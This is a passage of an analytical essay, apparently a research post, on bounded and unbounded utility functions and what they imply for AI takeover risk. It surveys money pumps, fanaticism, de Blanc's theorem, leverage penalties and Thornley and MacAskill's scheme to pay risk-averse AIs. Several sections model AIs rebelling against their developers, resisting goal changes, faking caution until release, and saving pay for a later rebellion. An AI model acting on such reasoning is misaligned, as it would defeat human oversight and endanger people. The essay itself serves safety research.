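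Expected utility with a bounded function ranks all St Petersburg lotteries and keeps dominance. This weakens another possible reply, that every theory does something odd with these lotteries, so odd results there prove little. On that view, principles that work for finite gambles may just need a narrower scope. But if an agent can mix gambles that are all better than X and get something worse than X, it's doubtful that the numbers it assigns to gambles are utilities in the usual sense. It may still maximise an unbounded function over a narrower range of gambles.

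### Sure losses

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how an agent that accepts infinite gambles can lose money. Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers her a separate ticket, B, plus $100 in exchange for A. The ride to the stranger's house costs $50, so Lin sets off expecting to end up with B and an extra $50. On the doorstep she learns that B has paid out $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so she was certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

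Economists call a set of trades like this a money pump. Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that Lin knows the stranger is coming to tell her what A has paid and then offer to swap it for B if she pays $100. She knows she will accept, because any sum A has paid will look worse to her than an unresolved ticket. But for now she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100. So she pays the stranger $50 to stay away, although she could have listened, refused the swap and kept the money.

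Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into a list of separate cases, which may be infinite, and B is at least as good as A in every case, then B is at least as good overall. If B is also better in some case, it is better overall. Lin prefers B to A given any result for A, and prefers A to B given any result for B. Savage's sure-thing principle is the same except that the list must be finite.

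Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite principle apply equally to the infinite one. An agent that violates either principle can choose a plan that is sure to do worse than another, foresee that it will regret its choice, or reject the advice of a friend who shares its goals and knows more. Some philosophers reply that Lin's earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, who can both act rationally and still lose. Russell and Isaacs point out that this would equally excuse someone who violated the finite principle. They make a good case for treating the two principles alike, though a reader could respond by doubting both.

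Their principle rules out any endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last. It doesn't quite require bounded utility, because it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. In their example, Maggie thinks the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. She picks whichever option gives the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties, which keeps her safe from Lin's losses.

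An AI could regard total victory as Maggie regards the aquarium. It would prefer any chance of victory, however small, to a safe outcome with none, so its takeover threshold would be zero. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, it would not need a larger prize to accept a smaller chance of success. No money pump of Lin's kind would reveal anything wrong with its preferences.

Russell and Isaacs end by doubting their own conclusion. They quote Vann McGee's complaint that someone with a bounded utility function should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness starts far enough in the future. That seems mad to them, while someone who would accept any small chance of a long enough life seems perfectly reasonable. They say they're "not sure what to think" about these arguments.

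### What a bound costs

The case for unbounded utility is strongest when we look at a series of small steps. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

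Any way of ranking these tickets has an unattractive feature. A reckless agent gives up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something large enough. A timid agent sometimes refuses a tiny extra risk no matter how much larger the prize becomes. An agent that is neither must have intransitive preferences, preferring each ticket to the one before but not the last to the first. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit, and timid otherwise.

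Suppose the dying person's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the number of years. They accept the first three swaps and then stop, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. They would refuse a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years, or of any other number, because the utility of 1,000 years is already so close to the maximum. If we are worried about what a powerful agent will do to its rivals, we want it to refuse in this way, but the same refusal looks much less sensible in a person deciding how long to live.

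Beckstead and Thomas describe several other problems with timidity. Suppose a coin toss gives either 10^10 years of happy life, which is close to the best a life could be, or an hour of misery. A timid agent will refuse to extend the happy life to 10^80 years if that would also extend the misery by one second.

Timidity can also make a choice depend on distant things that the agent can't affect. Suppose an agent's utility is again 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is now the total number of paperclips, and there is an even chance that a faraway galaxy already contains 5,000 of them. The agent can choose a bet that yields a trillion more paperclips if the galaxy has some, or one that yields 5,000 if the galaxy has none and the agent also wins a one-in-a-trillion draw. It picks the second bet, because with 5,000 paperclips already there, even a trillion more would add only about 2 × 10^-22 to its utility.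 An agent with constant absolute risk aversion can ignore its existing wealth only when that wealth doesn't depend on the same events as the bet.

Bounded agents take some long shots too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world is near its maximum value and nothing anyone does now adds much. A bounded agent might therefore pass up a benefit for everyone alive in favor of one that helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely case that the past was terrible.

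Another way to refuse the devil is to ignore small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within a day. But a shuffled pack of cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders, so someone who ignored every improbable outcome would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst results of a gamble, up to some small probability, except to break ties. The cut-off then matters far too much, because saving one life with a probability just above it beats saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. A paperclip maximiser with a cut-off of 0.00001 would still risk everything on a 0.000011 chance of a large enough victory.

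*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends discounting against the devil by applying it twice, on the assumption that each drop in probability is too small to count. An agent would have to do this carefully. If it ignores every drop of 0.1% and also ignores the final chance of one in 10^21, it will prefer each ticket to the one before it and the first ticket to the last, so the devil could sell it the same tickets over and over.

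A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to every safe finite outcome. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. It follows because a probability p of infinitely many paperclips is at least as good as the same probability of any finite number, and some finite number is large enough to make that gamble better than whatever the agent could safely have. An obsessed agent would fight a rival or keep the peace depending on which gave it the better chance of an infinite prize. The size of the reachable universe would matter only as a means to that prize.

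### Acting on a finite list

None of these contradictions would stop a machine from acting. If an agent compares its options over a finite list of possibilities, its preferences over those gambles can meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Its takeover threshold is then an ordinary number, and a large enough prize on the list will still make it fight. The money pumps don't offer much protection either. To exploit Lin, someone has to convince her that the tickets are genuine and then tell her what one of them has paid, and a rival could rarely do that to an AI.

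However, the agent's choice may depend on where its list ends. Suppose it is deciding whether to fight or keep the peace, and it considers scenarios from most to least likely. Scenario k has probability 1/2^k and a prize of 3^k paperclips. The agent gets the prize in odd-numbered scenarios only if it fights, and in even-numbered ones only if it keeps the peace.

| Scenarios considered | Expected paperclips from fighting | Expected paperclips from peace | Choice |
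|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 | fight |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | peace |
| 3 | 4.88 | 2.25 | fight |
| 4 | 4.88 | 7.31 | peace |
| 5 | 12.47 | 7.31 | fight |

The agent's choice between peace and war changes every time it considers another scenario, because the new scenario always outweighs the net advantage that the earlier ones gave to one option. It would choose peace after considering a thousand scenarios, but war after considering one more. Even a rival that knew the agent's goals perfectly could not predict its choice without also knowing how many scenarios it would consider.

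If the agent instead used a bounded utility function that scored n paperclips as n/(1 + n), its choice would stay the same however many scenarios it considered. In this example it would always choose to fight, because the most likely scenario favours fighting and the later ones add less and less.

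## Whether a computing or trained agent can have such a function

The agent that changed its mind with every added scenario had to stop its list somewhere. A more thorough agent would consider every world that a computer program could describe, and give each at least a little probability. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal AI, works like this. But de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that such an agent can't use an unbounded utility function that a computer could calculate.

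### A theorem about every possible program

In the theorem, the agent picks an action and the environment returns an outcome. Actions and outcomes are numbered, so an environment is a function that gives an outcome for each action. It is computable if some program can calculate it, given enough time and memory. There are three assumptions:

1. The agent gives some probability to every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far.
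2. These probabilities have a computable floor. All programs stand in one numbered list, and a single calculation must give, for any place on the list, a positive number that the probability of that program's environment doesn't fall below.
3. The agent's utility function is computable and unbounded.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any action the agent hasn't yet tried does not converge to a finite number, however many environments we include in the sum. Expected utility always converges if the function is bounded, so a computable utility function works for this agent if and only if it is bounded.

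The usual way of favouring simple hypotheses satisfies the second assumption. It halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it, so 20 extra bits make the hypothesis about a million times less likely. For its low probability to offset a prize of 10^100 paperclips, a hypothesis would need a program about 332 bits long, which is plausible for a description of a whole imaginary world. Offsetting 10^(10^100) paperclips would take about 3 × 10^100 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a very short program can define the number 10^(10^100).

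Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on the list prints before stopping. No computable function exceeds B(n) for every n. To prove this, suppose some computable function F did. Then we could write a program that looks up its own place on the list, p, and prints F(p). That program is one of the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F exceeds B(n) for every n.

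Each record-holding program can be turned into an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen. If the agent tries the new action, the environment runs the program and delivers an outcome worth at least the number printed. The conversion is computable and the probabilities have a computable lower bound, so the odds against these environments grow no faster than some computable function. B(n) exceeds that function infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility multiplied by probability of at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

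A paperclip maximiser's utility is never negative, so every untried action has infinite expected utility, whether that action is fighting or keeping the peace. This is true even if no stranger makes it an offer. It could spend its time reciting random passwords in case one of them unlocked a richer layer of physics, and conquest would not have a higher expected utility.

Two years later, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its endless sequence of perceptions. De Blanc acknowledges that this assumption about utility is questionable, because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about their friends. The later theorem doesn't cover a paperclip maximiser, because its utility depends on the number of paperclips and not on its perceptions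 of them. The earlier theorem does cover it, if we read the theorem's outcomes as numbers of paperclips.

The 2009 paper also lists ways to avoid this problem. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, and whether expected utility is finite would then depend on the function. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or its utility could be uncomputable. For example, an agent might value complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce what it perceives. Its utility has no upper limit, but a short program can't produce perceptions that it values highly, so its expected utility is finite. De Blanc thought the simplest solution might be a bounded function.

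### An attempted counterexample

One proposed counterexample to the theorem is an agent whose hypotheses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where hypothesis i has a probability of 3/4^i and never yields more than 2^i units of utility. The agent's expected utility is at most 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3, even though the possible utilities have no upper limit. However, the agent violates the theorem's first assumption because it leaves out nearly all computable environments, including ones that match its own hypotheses on everything observed so far and then do something different. The person who proposed the example accepted this objection.

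The example still describes a possible agent, and arguably a more sensible one. To meet the first assumption, an agent must give some probability to the idea that the laws of physics hold at all times except 21 October 2011. If it can give such ideas zero probability, its utility can be unbounded. But it could then never discover that one of them was true, however strong the evidence.

Another attempt keeps every hypothesis. Suppose the agent has a limited set of actions, and we divide each hypothesis's probability by one plus the largest prize it offers for any action. Bigger prizes then get proportionally smaller probabilities, and the total stays finite. By the theorem, this agent must break the second assumption. It does because the prizes in its hypotheses can grow like B(n), which leaves the probabilities of those hypotheses with no computable lower bound.

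The theorem is easy to oversell because it requires an odd kind of minimum probability. The agent must assign that minimum to the environment a program describes without knowing whether the program describes one, since many programs never stop running. A computing agent can have an unbounded utility function if it rules some possibilities out, or if it applies the leverage penalty, which means counting large stakes as evidence against a hypothesis.

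### Making large stakes unlikely

A leverage penalty reduces a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the stakes involved. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for it. If a world contains n people and one of them can decide the fate of all the others, a person picked at random has a 1/n chance of being that one. The penalty must apply in addition to the usual complexity penalty. Otherwise the agent could face a 1/n chance of saving n lives, a 1/(n + 1) chance of saving n + 1 lives, and so on, each adding one to the expected number of lives saved.

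Hanson's reason for the penalty applies better to an agent that cares about people than to a paperclip maximiser. Paperclips don't make decisions, so it is hard to see why the maximiser should regard itself as a random draw from them. We could extend the idea to everything that one part of the world can affect, but then the penalty would lose much of its intuitive appeal.

The penalty would hardly affect stakes of the size that rivals might fight over. A prize of 10^50 paperclips starts with a penalty of 10^-50, which about 166 bits of evidence can cancel. A camera supplies far more than that in a second, but the bits count only if the agent would be very unlikely to see the same things in a less powerful position. An AI that could see it was running in a data centre, on a planet with no other civilisation in sight, would probably have enough evidence.

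To overcome the penalty on a prize of 10^(10^100) lives, the agent would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, but a century of observation at a million bits a second yields only about 3 × 10^15. Even if a stranger tore open the sky and rearranged the planets, the agent would be certain that the stranger's promise was false. It would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if the theory implied that people today could affect that many descendants.

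The agent might still pay the stranger. Suppose that seeing the sky open makes the promise a billion times more likely. The expected number of lives saved then rises from about one to about a billion, which is well worth five dollars. It seems reasonable for the agent's response to depend on the evidence and not on the size of the promise, but it is odd that the agent pays while almost certain that it is wasting the money.

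The penalty also looks like motivated reasoning, because it treats a claim as improbable on the grounds that believing it would lead to bad decisions, when we should form our beliefs before we make decisions. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* replies that we already do something similar when we favour simple hypotheses. If we start out thinking every sequence of 100 coin tosses is equally likely, then even after 99 heads in a row, the chance of heads on the last toss is still one half. To learn from experience, we must assume beforehand that some patterns are more likely than others, and perhaps the best defence of that assumption is that we need it.

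This is a fair comparison, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that many other assumptions would also let us learn, so usefulness alone doesn't justify choosing simplicity over them. It doesn't justify choosing the leverage penalty either, because a bounded utility function solves the same practical problem without changing any beliefs. Some long shots also survive the penalty. According to the essay, one vote in a close election with N voters might have a 1/N chance of changing a result that matters to N people, so it is reasonable to vote. An agent that reasoned like this would ignore someone who said only that an attack on its rivals might conceivably win it a universe, but it could still attack if it had good evidence of a one-in-a-million chance.

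According to *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, expected utility doesn't converge even with Hanson's version of the penalty. Let N be a vast number. There may be a world with N copies of the agent, where everyone who claims to have vast powers is lying. Copies that pay such people lose money, which is a reason to refuse. But there may also be a world with N² copies, where N of them meet strangers who really do control N lives each, which is a reason to pay. We then have to consider a world with N² copies and only liars, and so on. The advice never settles but keeps alternating, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ….

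Hanson's argument, however, concerns the agent's position in the world, and is no reason to expect the world's population to be finite. Dividing each probability by the size of the prize makes the sum converge, but only by penalising worlds for being large, which is hard to justify except by its results.

An agent might instead change what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a stranger who claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout it unless a paperclip maximiser hands over a few resources. The AI complies even if it gives the threat a probability of only 10^-12. It might therefore rewrite its utility function so that such threats no longer work. Like other visible changes of goal, this could leave it with more paperclips. But the change wouldn't help with hypotheses that involve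 no stranger. If the AI considers every computable hypothesis, it also couldn't use expected utility to decide whether to make the change, because both options would have infinite expected utility.

### A machine of finite size

Real computers have finite memory, and a machine that stores each utility in a fixed number of bits has a largest value it can store, so its utility function is bounded. In the common 64-bit format for numbers with a decimal point, the largest value is about 1.8 × 10^308. Physics may also impose a bound, if the part of space and time within our reach can turn out in only finitely many ways.

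These ceilings are so high that a 64-bit paperclip maximiser would accept the same long odds for 10^50 paperclips as an unbounded one. If a stranger asked it to give up 1,000 paperclips and promised it the largest number it could represent in return, it would refuse only if it thought the chance of getting them was below about 6 × 10^-306.

Limited precision would affect its choices sooner. The 64-bit format keeps only about 16 significant digits, so the numbers it can store near 10^50 are about 2 × 10^34 apart. If fighting and keeping the peace each had an expected payoff of about 10^50 paperclips, a rival's offer of a billion more for keeping the peace wouldn't affect the choice, because adding a billion wouldn't change the stored number.

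It is also debatable whether a memory limit bounds the machine's utility function. A pocket calculator can't add hundred-digit numbers, but we still say it adds, because the rule it follows applies to numbers of any size. A machine that counts paperclips might have an unbounded utility function in the same sense. If it ran out of digits, it could install more memory and keep counting. An agent whose rule sets a maximum would gain nothing from the extra memory.

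The argument about unbounded utility mixes two kinds of large number. Some are cosmically large, like 10^100, roughly the scale of what a universe like ours might contain. Others are mathematically large, like the tower of exponents 3^3^3^... with 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion) 3s in it. Nothing we know of in physics comes close to this number, but a short program can define it.

The theorem and Pascal's mugging depend on stakes of the second kind. With a ceiling as high as that tower, all the agent's sums would be finite, but it would still devote itself to whichever far-fetched hypothesis offered the best chance of getting near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10^100, it could ignore most such hypotheses and return to estimating its chances of conquering the galaxy. A proof that the agent's utility must be bounded would be little help to a rival, because cosmic stakes are enough to make an agent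 with linear utility fight at very poor odds, and a cheap computer can store numbers of that size.

### Does a trained system have a single utility function?

The agents above have a utility function because someone wrote one for them. Developers instead train today's leading AI systems, using an automatic process that adjusts a system's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score on a set of tasks. Developers do not write down any goals the resulting system may have.

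A trained agent may not have one utility function that covers everything. It might pursue one aim when it writes software and another when it gives medical advice, with nothing to determine how it would trade one off against the other. It might also have no settled attitude to a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^50 paperclips. Its utility would then be neither bounded nor unbounded, because its preferences would not cover the extreme cases that distinguish the two.

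Training may weed out fanatical maximisers, systems that pursue one fixed goal whatever the consequences. Because training works by small improvements, it tends to find strategies that are better than similar ones, but rarely the best of all. For example, an AI that makes red paint may make more of it, and score higher, if it secretly breaks a few rules. If it kills a hundred people, or a million, its developers delete it. Killing would raise its score only if it won a complete victory, and no series of small, rewarded steps leads there.

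Fanaticism is a handicap in ordinary work too. A fanatic asked which colour of shopfront customers like best might spend a year finding a shade 2% better than the one a more relaxed system found in a few days. If the developers decide that the red-paint AI should make blue paint instead, a fanatic has to resist at once or lose everything it wants, while a system without a fixed goal accepts the change and gets the next upgrade.

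This argument is strongest against agents with very low takeover thresholds. An agent that will attempt a takeover with a 10^-41 chance of success, and expects its developers to change its goal tomorrow, will attack today and almost certainly fail. An agent that needs better odds may survive. An agent that expects to keep its goal may also survive, because it can behave well until its chances improve, and training acts only on what a system does.

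The argument also assumes that AI abilities grow slowly, that taking over the world is hard, and that people punish bad behaviour. But a government that trains an AI for conquest would reward it for killing a hundred people, and then for killing a million. A company might overlook its AI's crimes while profits were rising. Someone could also build a fanatical maximiser on purpose, perhaps by asking a less fanatical AI to design it.

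But developers also want systems that can carry out long tasks, and this may favour open-ended goals. A months-long project will run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that has only learned what to do in familiar situations will get stuck, while one that looks for other ways to reach the goal will score higher. Many valuable tasks, such as making a company grow, also have no natural end. They reward a system for acquiring money, access and computing power that it can use later. Wanting more of these resources in general may be easier to learn than wanting just enough for each task.

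Both arguments could be right. The case against fanatics is mostly about how much risk a system will accept, and the case from long tasks is about whether any amount would be enough for it. Training might produce systems that always seek more but won't risk what they have to get it, like the logarithmic agent that would trade a 1% chance of the universe for about two units. Such a system would be a far less dangerous rival than one with linear utility, provided its caution extended to prizes much larger than any in its training.

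### What a bounded training score leaves open

Developers often score each task on a limited scale, say from 0 to 1, but the trained system's utility could still be unbounded. Developers use the score to adjust the system, which may come to value something else. For example, an apple-picking robot trained only on red apples may learn to pick red things, and so fail to pick green apples.

Even if a system learns to value the right thing, the score used in training may not determine the shape of its utility curve. Suppose developers train a system to make paperclips, and score n of them as n/(1 + n). A system with linear utility makes the same choices as one whose utility matches the score when every option has a certain result, but the two can differ when results are uncertain. Given a choice between 40 paperclips for sure and an even chance of 100 or none, the linear system gambles and scores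 about 0.50 on average. The other system takes the 40 and scores about 0.98, so training favours it.

Training can't include real gambles over 10^50 paperclips. If the largest prize in training is 10,000 paperclips, a system whose utility keeps levelling off beyond that number will get the same scores as one whose utility starts to rise in a straight line there.

A system that values the score itself might not have bounded utility either. Each task is worth at most 1, but a system that adds up its scores over all future tasks can always gain from another task. If it cares about the distant future as much as the present, there is no limit to the total it could want. It might then gain more from seizing control of the scoring and making sure nobody could ever switch it off than from doing any number of tasks well.

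Training a system on a score with no upper limit doesn't guarantee that it will have an unbounded utility function. A system scored on the number of paperclips it makes might learn only habits that work well in a factory. Developers could ask it to choose between gambles over whole universes, but it might never have had a reason to form preferences about them.

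## What a bound on utility prevents and what it does not

An agent with a bounded utility function won't stake everything on an arbitrarily small chance of victory. But if its goal is modest, it may still have reason to seize everything to make sure it achieves that goal.

### Taking everything to be sure

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make a million paperclips. Its utility is 1 if it has made them and 0 if it hasn't, so its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher recounts Bostrom's argument that this AI would never stop. It can't be completely certain that it has made the paperclips, because its evidence might be misleading. It would go on making them to reduce the remaining doubt, and might build a huge computer to look for some obscure way in which it had failed.

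One remedy is to let the AI stop once it is 95% sure it has achieved its goal. Bostrom replies that the AI might not reach 95% in a way people would find sensible. If a small factory and a planet covered in factories would both make it at least 95% sure, the instruction gives it no reason to prefer either.

A deadline works better, because if the AI must make its paperclips by midnight, nothing it does afterward can improve its chances. A yearly quota also helps, because an AI that seized the planet to recount this year's paperclips might provoke people into stopping next year's production. After a few thousand recounts, that risk is far greater than the risk of a miscount.

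The takeover threshold shows how much risk an agent would accept for the sake of certainty. Suppose an agent wants 100 paperclips, and more would add nothing. If it keeps the peace, it is 99.9% sure of having them. Total control would make it 99.9999% sure, and a failed bid would leave it with none. It bids only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

p × 0.999999 > 0.999,

which means that p must be above about 99.9%. Even if total control made the paperclips perfectly safe, the threshold would be 99.9%.

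The agent is cautious here because it is already secure. If peace gave it only a 60% chance of keeping its paperclips, it would try for total victory at any chance of success much above 60%. The threshold can fall much further if the agent wants its 100 paperclips to last a million years. The earlier agent had only a 1 in 22,000 chance of keeping control for that long beside its rival. If this agent faced the same rival and victory would make its paperclips safe, it would fight with a chance of winning only slightly above 1 in 22,000, even though its utility never exceeds 1.

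A bound also doesn't restrain an agent that can take everything without risk. If nobody could resist, the agent would seize control to raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999%. This might take little effort, since a single probe that copies itself could eventually bring it the resources of many galaxies.

### Agents that settle for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, while a maximiser looks for the best one. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may be just as dangerous as a maximiser. In his example, a satisficer has a target of nine expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having made ten. It could work out a complicated plan to reach the target, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. The rewrite may be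 easier, and a maximiser should make at least as many paperclips unless others punish it for being one.

A commenter on the essay described a case in which a satisficer can expect to reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

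But Sally's utility is unbounded. She measures her prospects by the average number of paperclips, so she would be content with a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 of them, because the average is ten. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would value that gamble at 9 × 10^-100, and would much prefer nine paperclips for certain. Armstrong agreed that such an agent is already a maximiser, so it has nothing to gain from becoming one. Another commenter added that it might avoid trying to take over the world, because others would oppose it and it could be defeated. It would do better to make modest demands that others are likely to grant.

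An agent that wants nothing beyond its target may not care what happens after reaching it. To get its paperclips quickly, it might build a machine that gathers resources without limit. Once it had the paperclips, it would have no reason to switch the machine off. The machine, which might itself have an unbounded utility function, would then be a more dangerous rival than the agent.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on these failures, suggests some kinds of preference that make ambitious projects less attractive, including risk aversion, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Thornley and MacAskill have since worked out in detail what risk aversion would do.

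### The price of cooperation

The agent with 100 paperclips keeps the peace because it already has nearly everything it wants. The training that Thornley and MacAskill propose would deliberately put AIs in that position by making a modest payment almost as good to them as the whole universe. The training would do little harm if the AIs had the goals their developers intended, and would serve as a second safeguard if they did not.

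The target is a CARA function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw). Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and a sets how quickly utility levels off. Their main example uses a = 0.01. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it a practically unlimited sum, with a utility of almost exactly 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. People promise it x dollars if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Then:

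- Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
- Cooperating is better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1 − 0.5/0.51, which is 1/51.
- So x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 0.5/0.51 of the universe, or about 98% of it.

If a is ten thousand times smaller, the sum is ten thousand times larger, about $3.93 million. (Thornley and MacAskill give $3.94 million, which is their rounded $394 multiplied by ten thousand.) Such an AI hardly seems risk-averse about small sums. It values $1,000 for sure about as much as an even chance of $2,001, but it would take a 51% chance of a few million dollars over a 50% chance of the universe.

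Let q be the AI's probability that people will pay, and r its probability that a rebellion would succeed. The same steps show that the payment must exceed

(1/a) × ln(q / (q − r)).

| Chance of payment (q) | Chance of successful rebellion (r) | Payment needed if a = 0.01 | Payment needed if a = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 | $118,000 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
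| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.60 million |
| 99% | 99.9% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

The formula gives an answer only if q is greater than r, which means the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Cooperation can never be worth more than q, because even an enormous payment has a utility below 1. So an AI that is almost sure of winning will rebel unless it is even more sure that people will pay.

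Extremely powerful AIs may well be that confident, so Thornley and MacAskill hope people can first pay weaker ones to reveal any unintended goals, look for security flaws, monitor other AIs, and do the research needed to make later systems trustworthy.

### How cautious should the AI be?

At an interest rate of 10% a year, $394 today is worth about the same as a wage of 10 cents a day. The $3.94 million is worth about $1,000 a day, probably still much less than a superintelligent AI's work would be worth. But developers may run many copies of one AI. If each copy cares only about its own pay, they have to pay every copy, and a million copies at $1,000 a day would cost a billion dollars a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying each copy, in case the copies don't care about one another. If an expensive AI turned out to have unintended goals, developers could run fewer copies and study it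 instead.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With a risk-aversion coefficient of a = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09. If a is above roughly 0.07, the AI prefers to steal, because $10 gives it more than half of its maximum possible utility.

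Thornley and MacAskill advise paying an AI tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, in case people have misjudged its caution or its trust in them. The AI might save its wages to pay for a rebellion later, but Thornley and MacAskill think it would be too averse to risky investments to grow rich from its savings. They also expect it to worry that people would shut it down if they saw it spending money suspiciously.

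An AI that is cautious with its own money can still take risks with other people's. Hedge funds already pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. Risk-averse AIs are also cheap to motivate. The earlier AI wanted about 2% of the universe in return for a proof that would slightly reduce its chances of rebellion. If it had the utility function with a = 0.01, it would do the same work for $1.99.

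When people can't yet judge an AI's work, they can promise to pay for it later. This gives the AI a reason to do work that people will still approve of once they understand it. If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, it values about $633 in five years as much as $394 today.

### Teaching caution with real money

The simplest form of training offers an AI real choices, such as $4 for sure or an even chance of $10. Developers reward it for choosing the option with the higher expected utility under the target function, and let it spend its winnings. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) makes this easier than other kinds of risk aversion would, because the right choice doesn't depend on how rich the AI is. Developers therefore don't need to know how much money it thinks it has or expects to get.

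A second method adds payments to ordinary training. Developers already score an AI's performance on tasks, and they could set each payment so that the AI's utility rises in proportion to its score. Suppose a = 0.01 and each completed task should add 0.1 to utility. The first task then pays about $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. A tenth task would have to raise utility to 1, which no payment can do, so developers have to choose in advance how much utility each task adds. An AI that learns to maximize its average score under this scheme also learns to maximize its expected utility from money.

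The method teaches nothing about risk on tasks that an AI can only pass or fail. With just two possible payments, every AI tries to make the larger one as likely as possible, whatever its attitude to risk. Developers could avoid this problem by letting the AI bet on its own success.

Thornley and MacAskill favor making the AI care about real money rather than worthless points, even though points would be cheaper. An AI trained to care about points might come to value both points and paperclips. It could then be very cautious about points and still gamble on a universe of paperclips. Real money can buy paperclips, so they think that training an AI to be cautious about money will also affect how it values what money can buy.

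None of this shows what the AI would do if it had a real chance of taking over the world. An AI that already wanted the universe could fake caution until developers released it. Thornley and MacAskill think that, because the target function is simple, developers might instil caution before an AI understood its situation well enough to fake it. They add that almost any goal would be safe if it came with enough risk aversion, and that even a rough approximation to CARA would give some protection. Developers can test whether caution learned from small prizes extends to larger ones, and early experiments suggest that it partly does.

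### Rebelling for safety's sake

CARA utility functions have no lower bound, so a risk-averse AI with such a utility function might rebel to prevent a catastrophe. The AI in the earlier example, which hated red paperclips, cooperated instead because payment would make the catastrophe less bad.

The payment it needed was the same 393, in paperclips instead of dollars. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is c, a successful rebellion would prevent it, and the AI could still spend its pay if it happened. Rebellion leaves a c × (1 − r) chance of the full catastrophe, and cooperation leaves a c × (1 − q) chance of the full catastrophe and a c × q chance of a milder one. When the catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh everything else, the payment must exceed

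(1/a) × ln(cq / (cq − cr)).

The c cancels, which leaves the earlier formula. So if these assumptions hold, the danger of a catastrophe doesn't make the AI more expensive.

A risk-averse AI might also rebel because people are unpredictable. If it cares about the number of paperclips in the world, its small payments won't determine that number. They might change where people go and when they have children, and so which people are born and what companies they start. The AI could prevent this uncertainty by taking control of the world.

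Suppose a successful rebellion would let the AI make just 1,000 paperclips. Without uncertainty about how people will behave, the AI cooperates for slightly more than 392.95 paperclips. However much uncertainty there is, 393.18 is enough, because a failed rebellion leaves the AI just as exposed to unpredictable people as cooperation does. The increase is even smaller if victory is worth more than 1,000 paperclips.

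### Orders it might refuse

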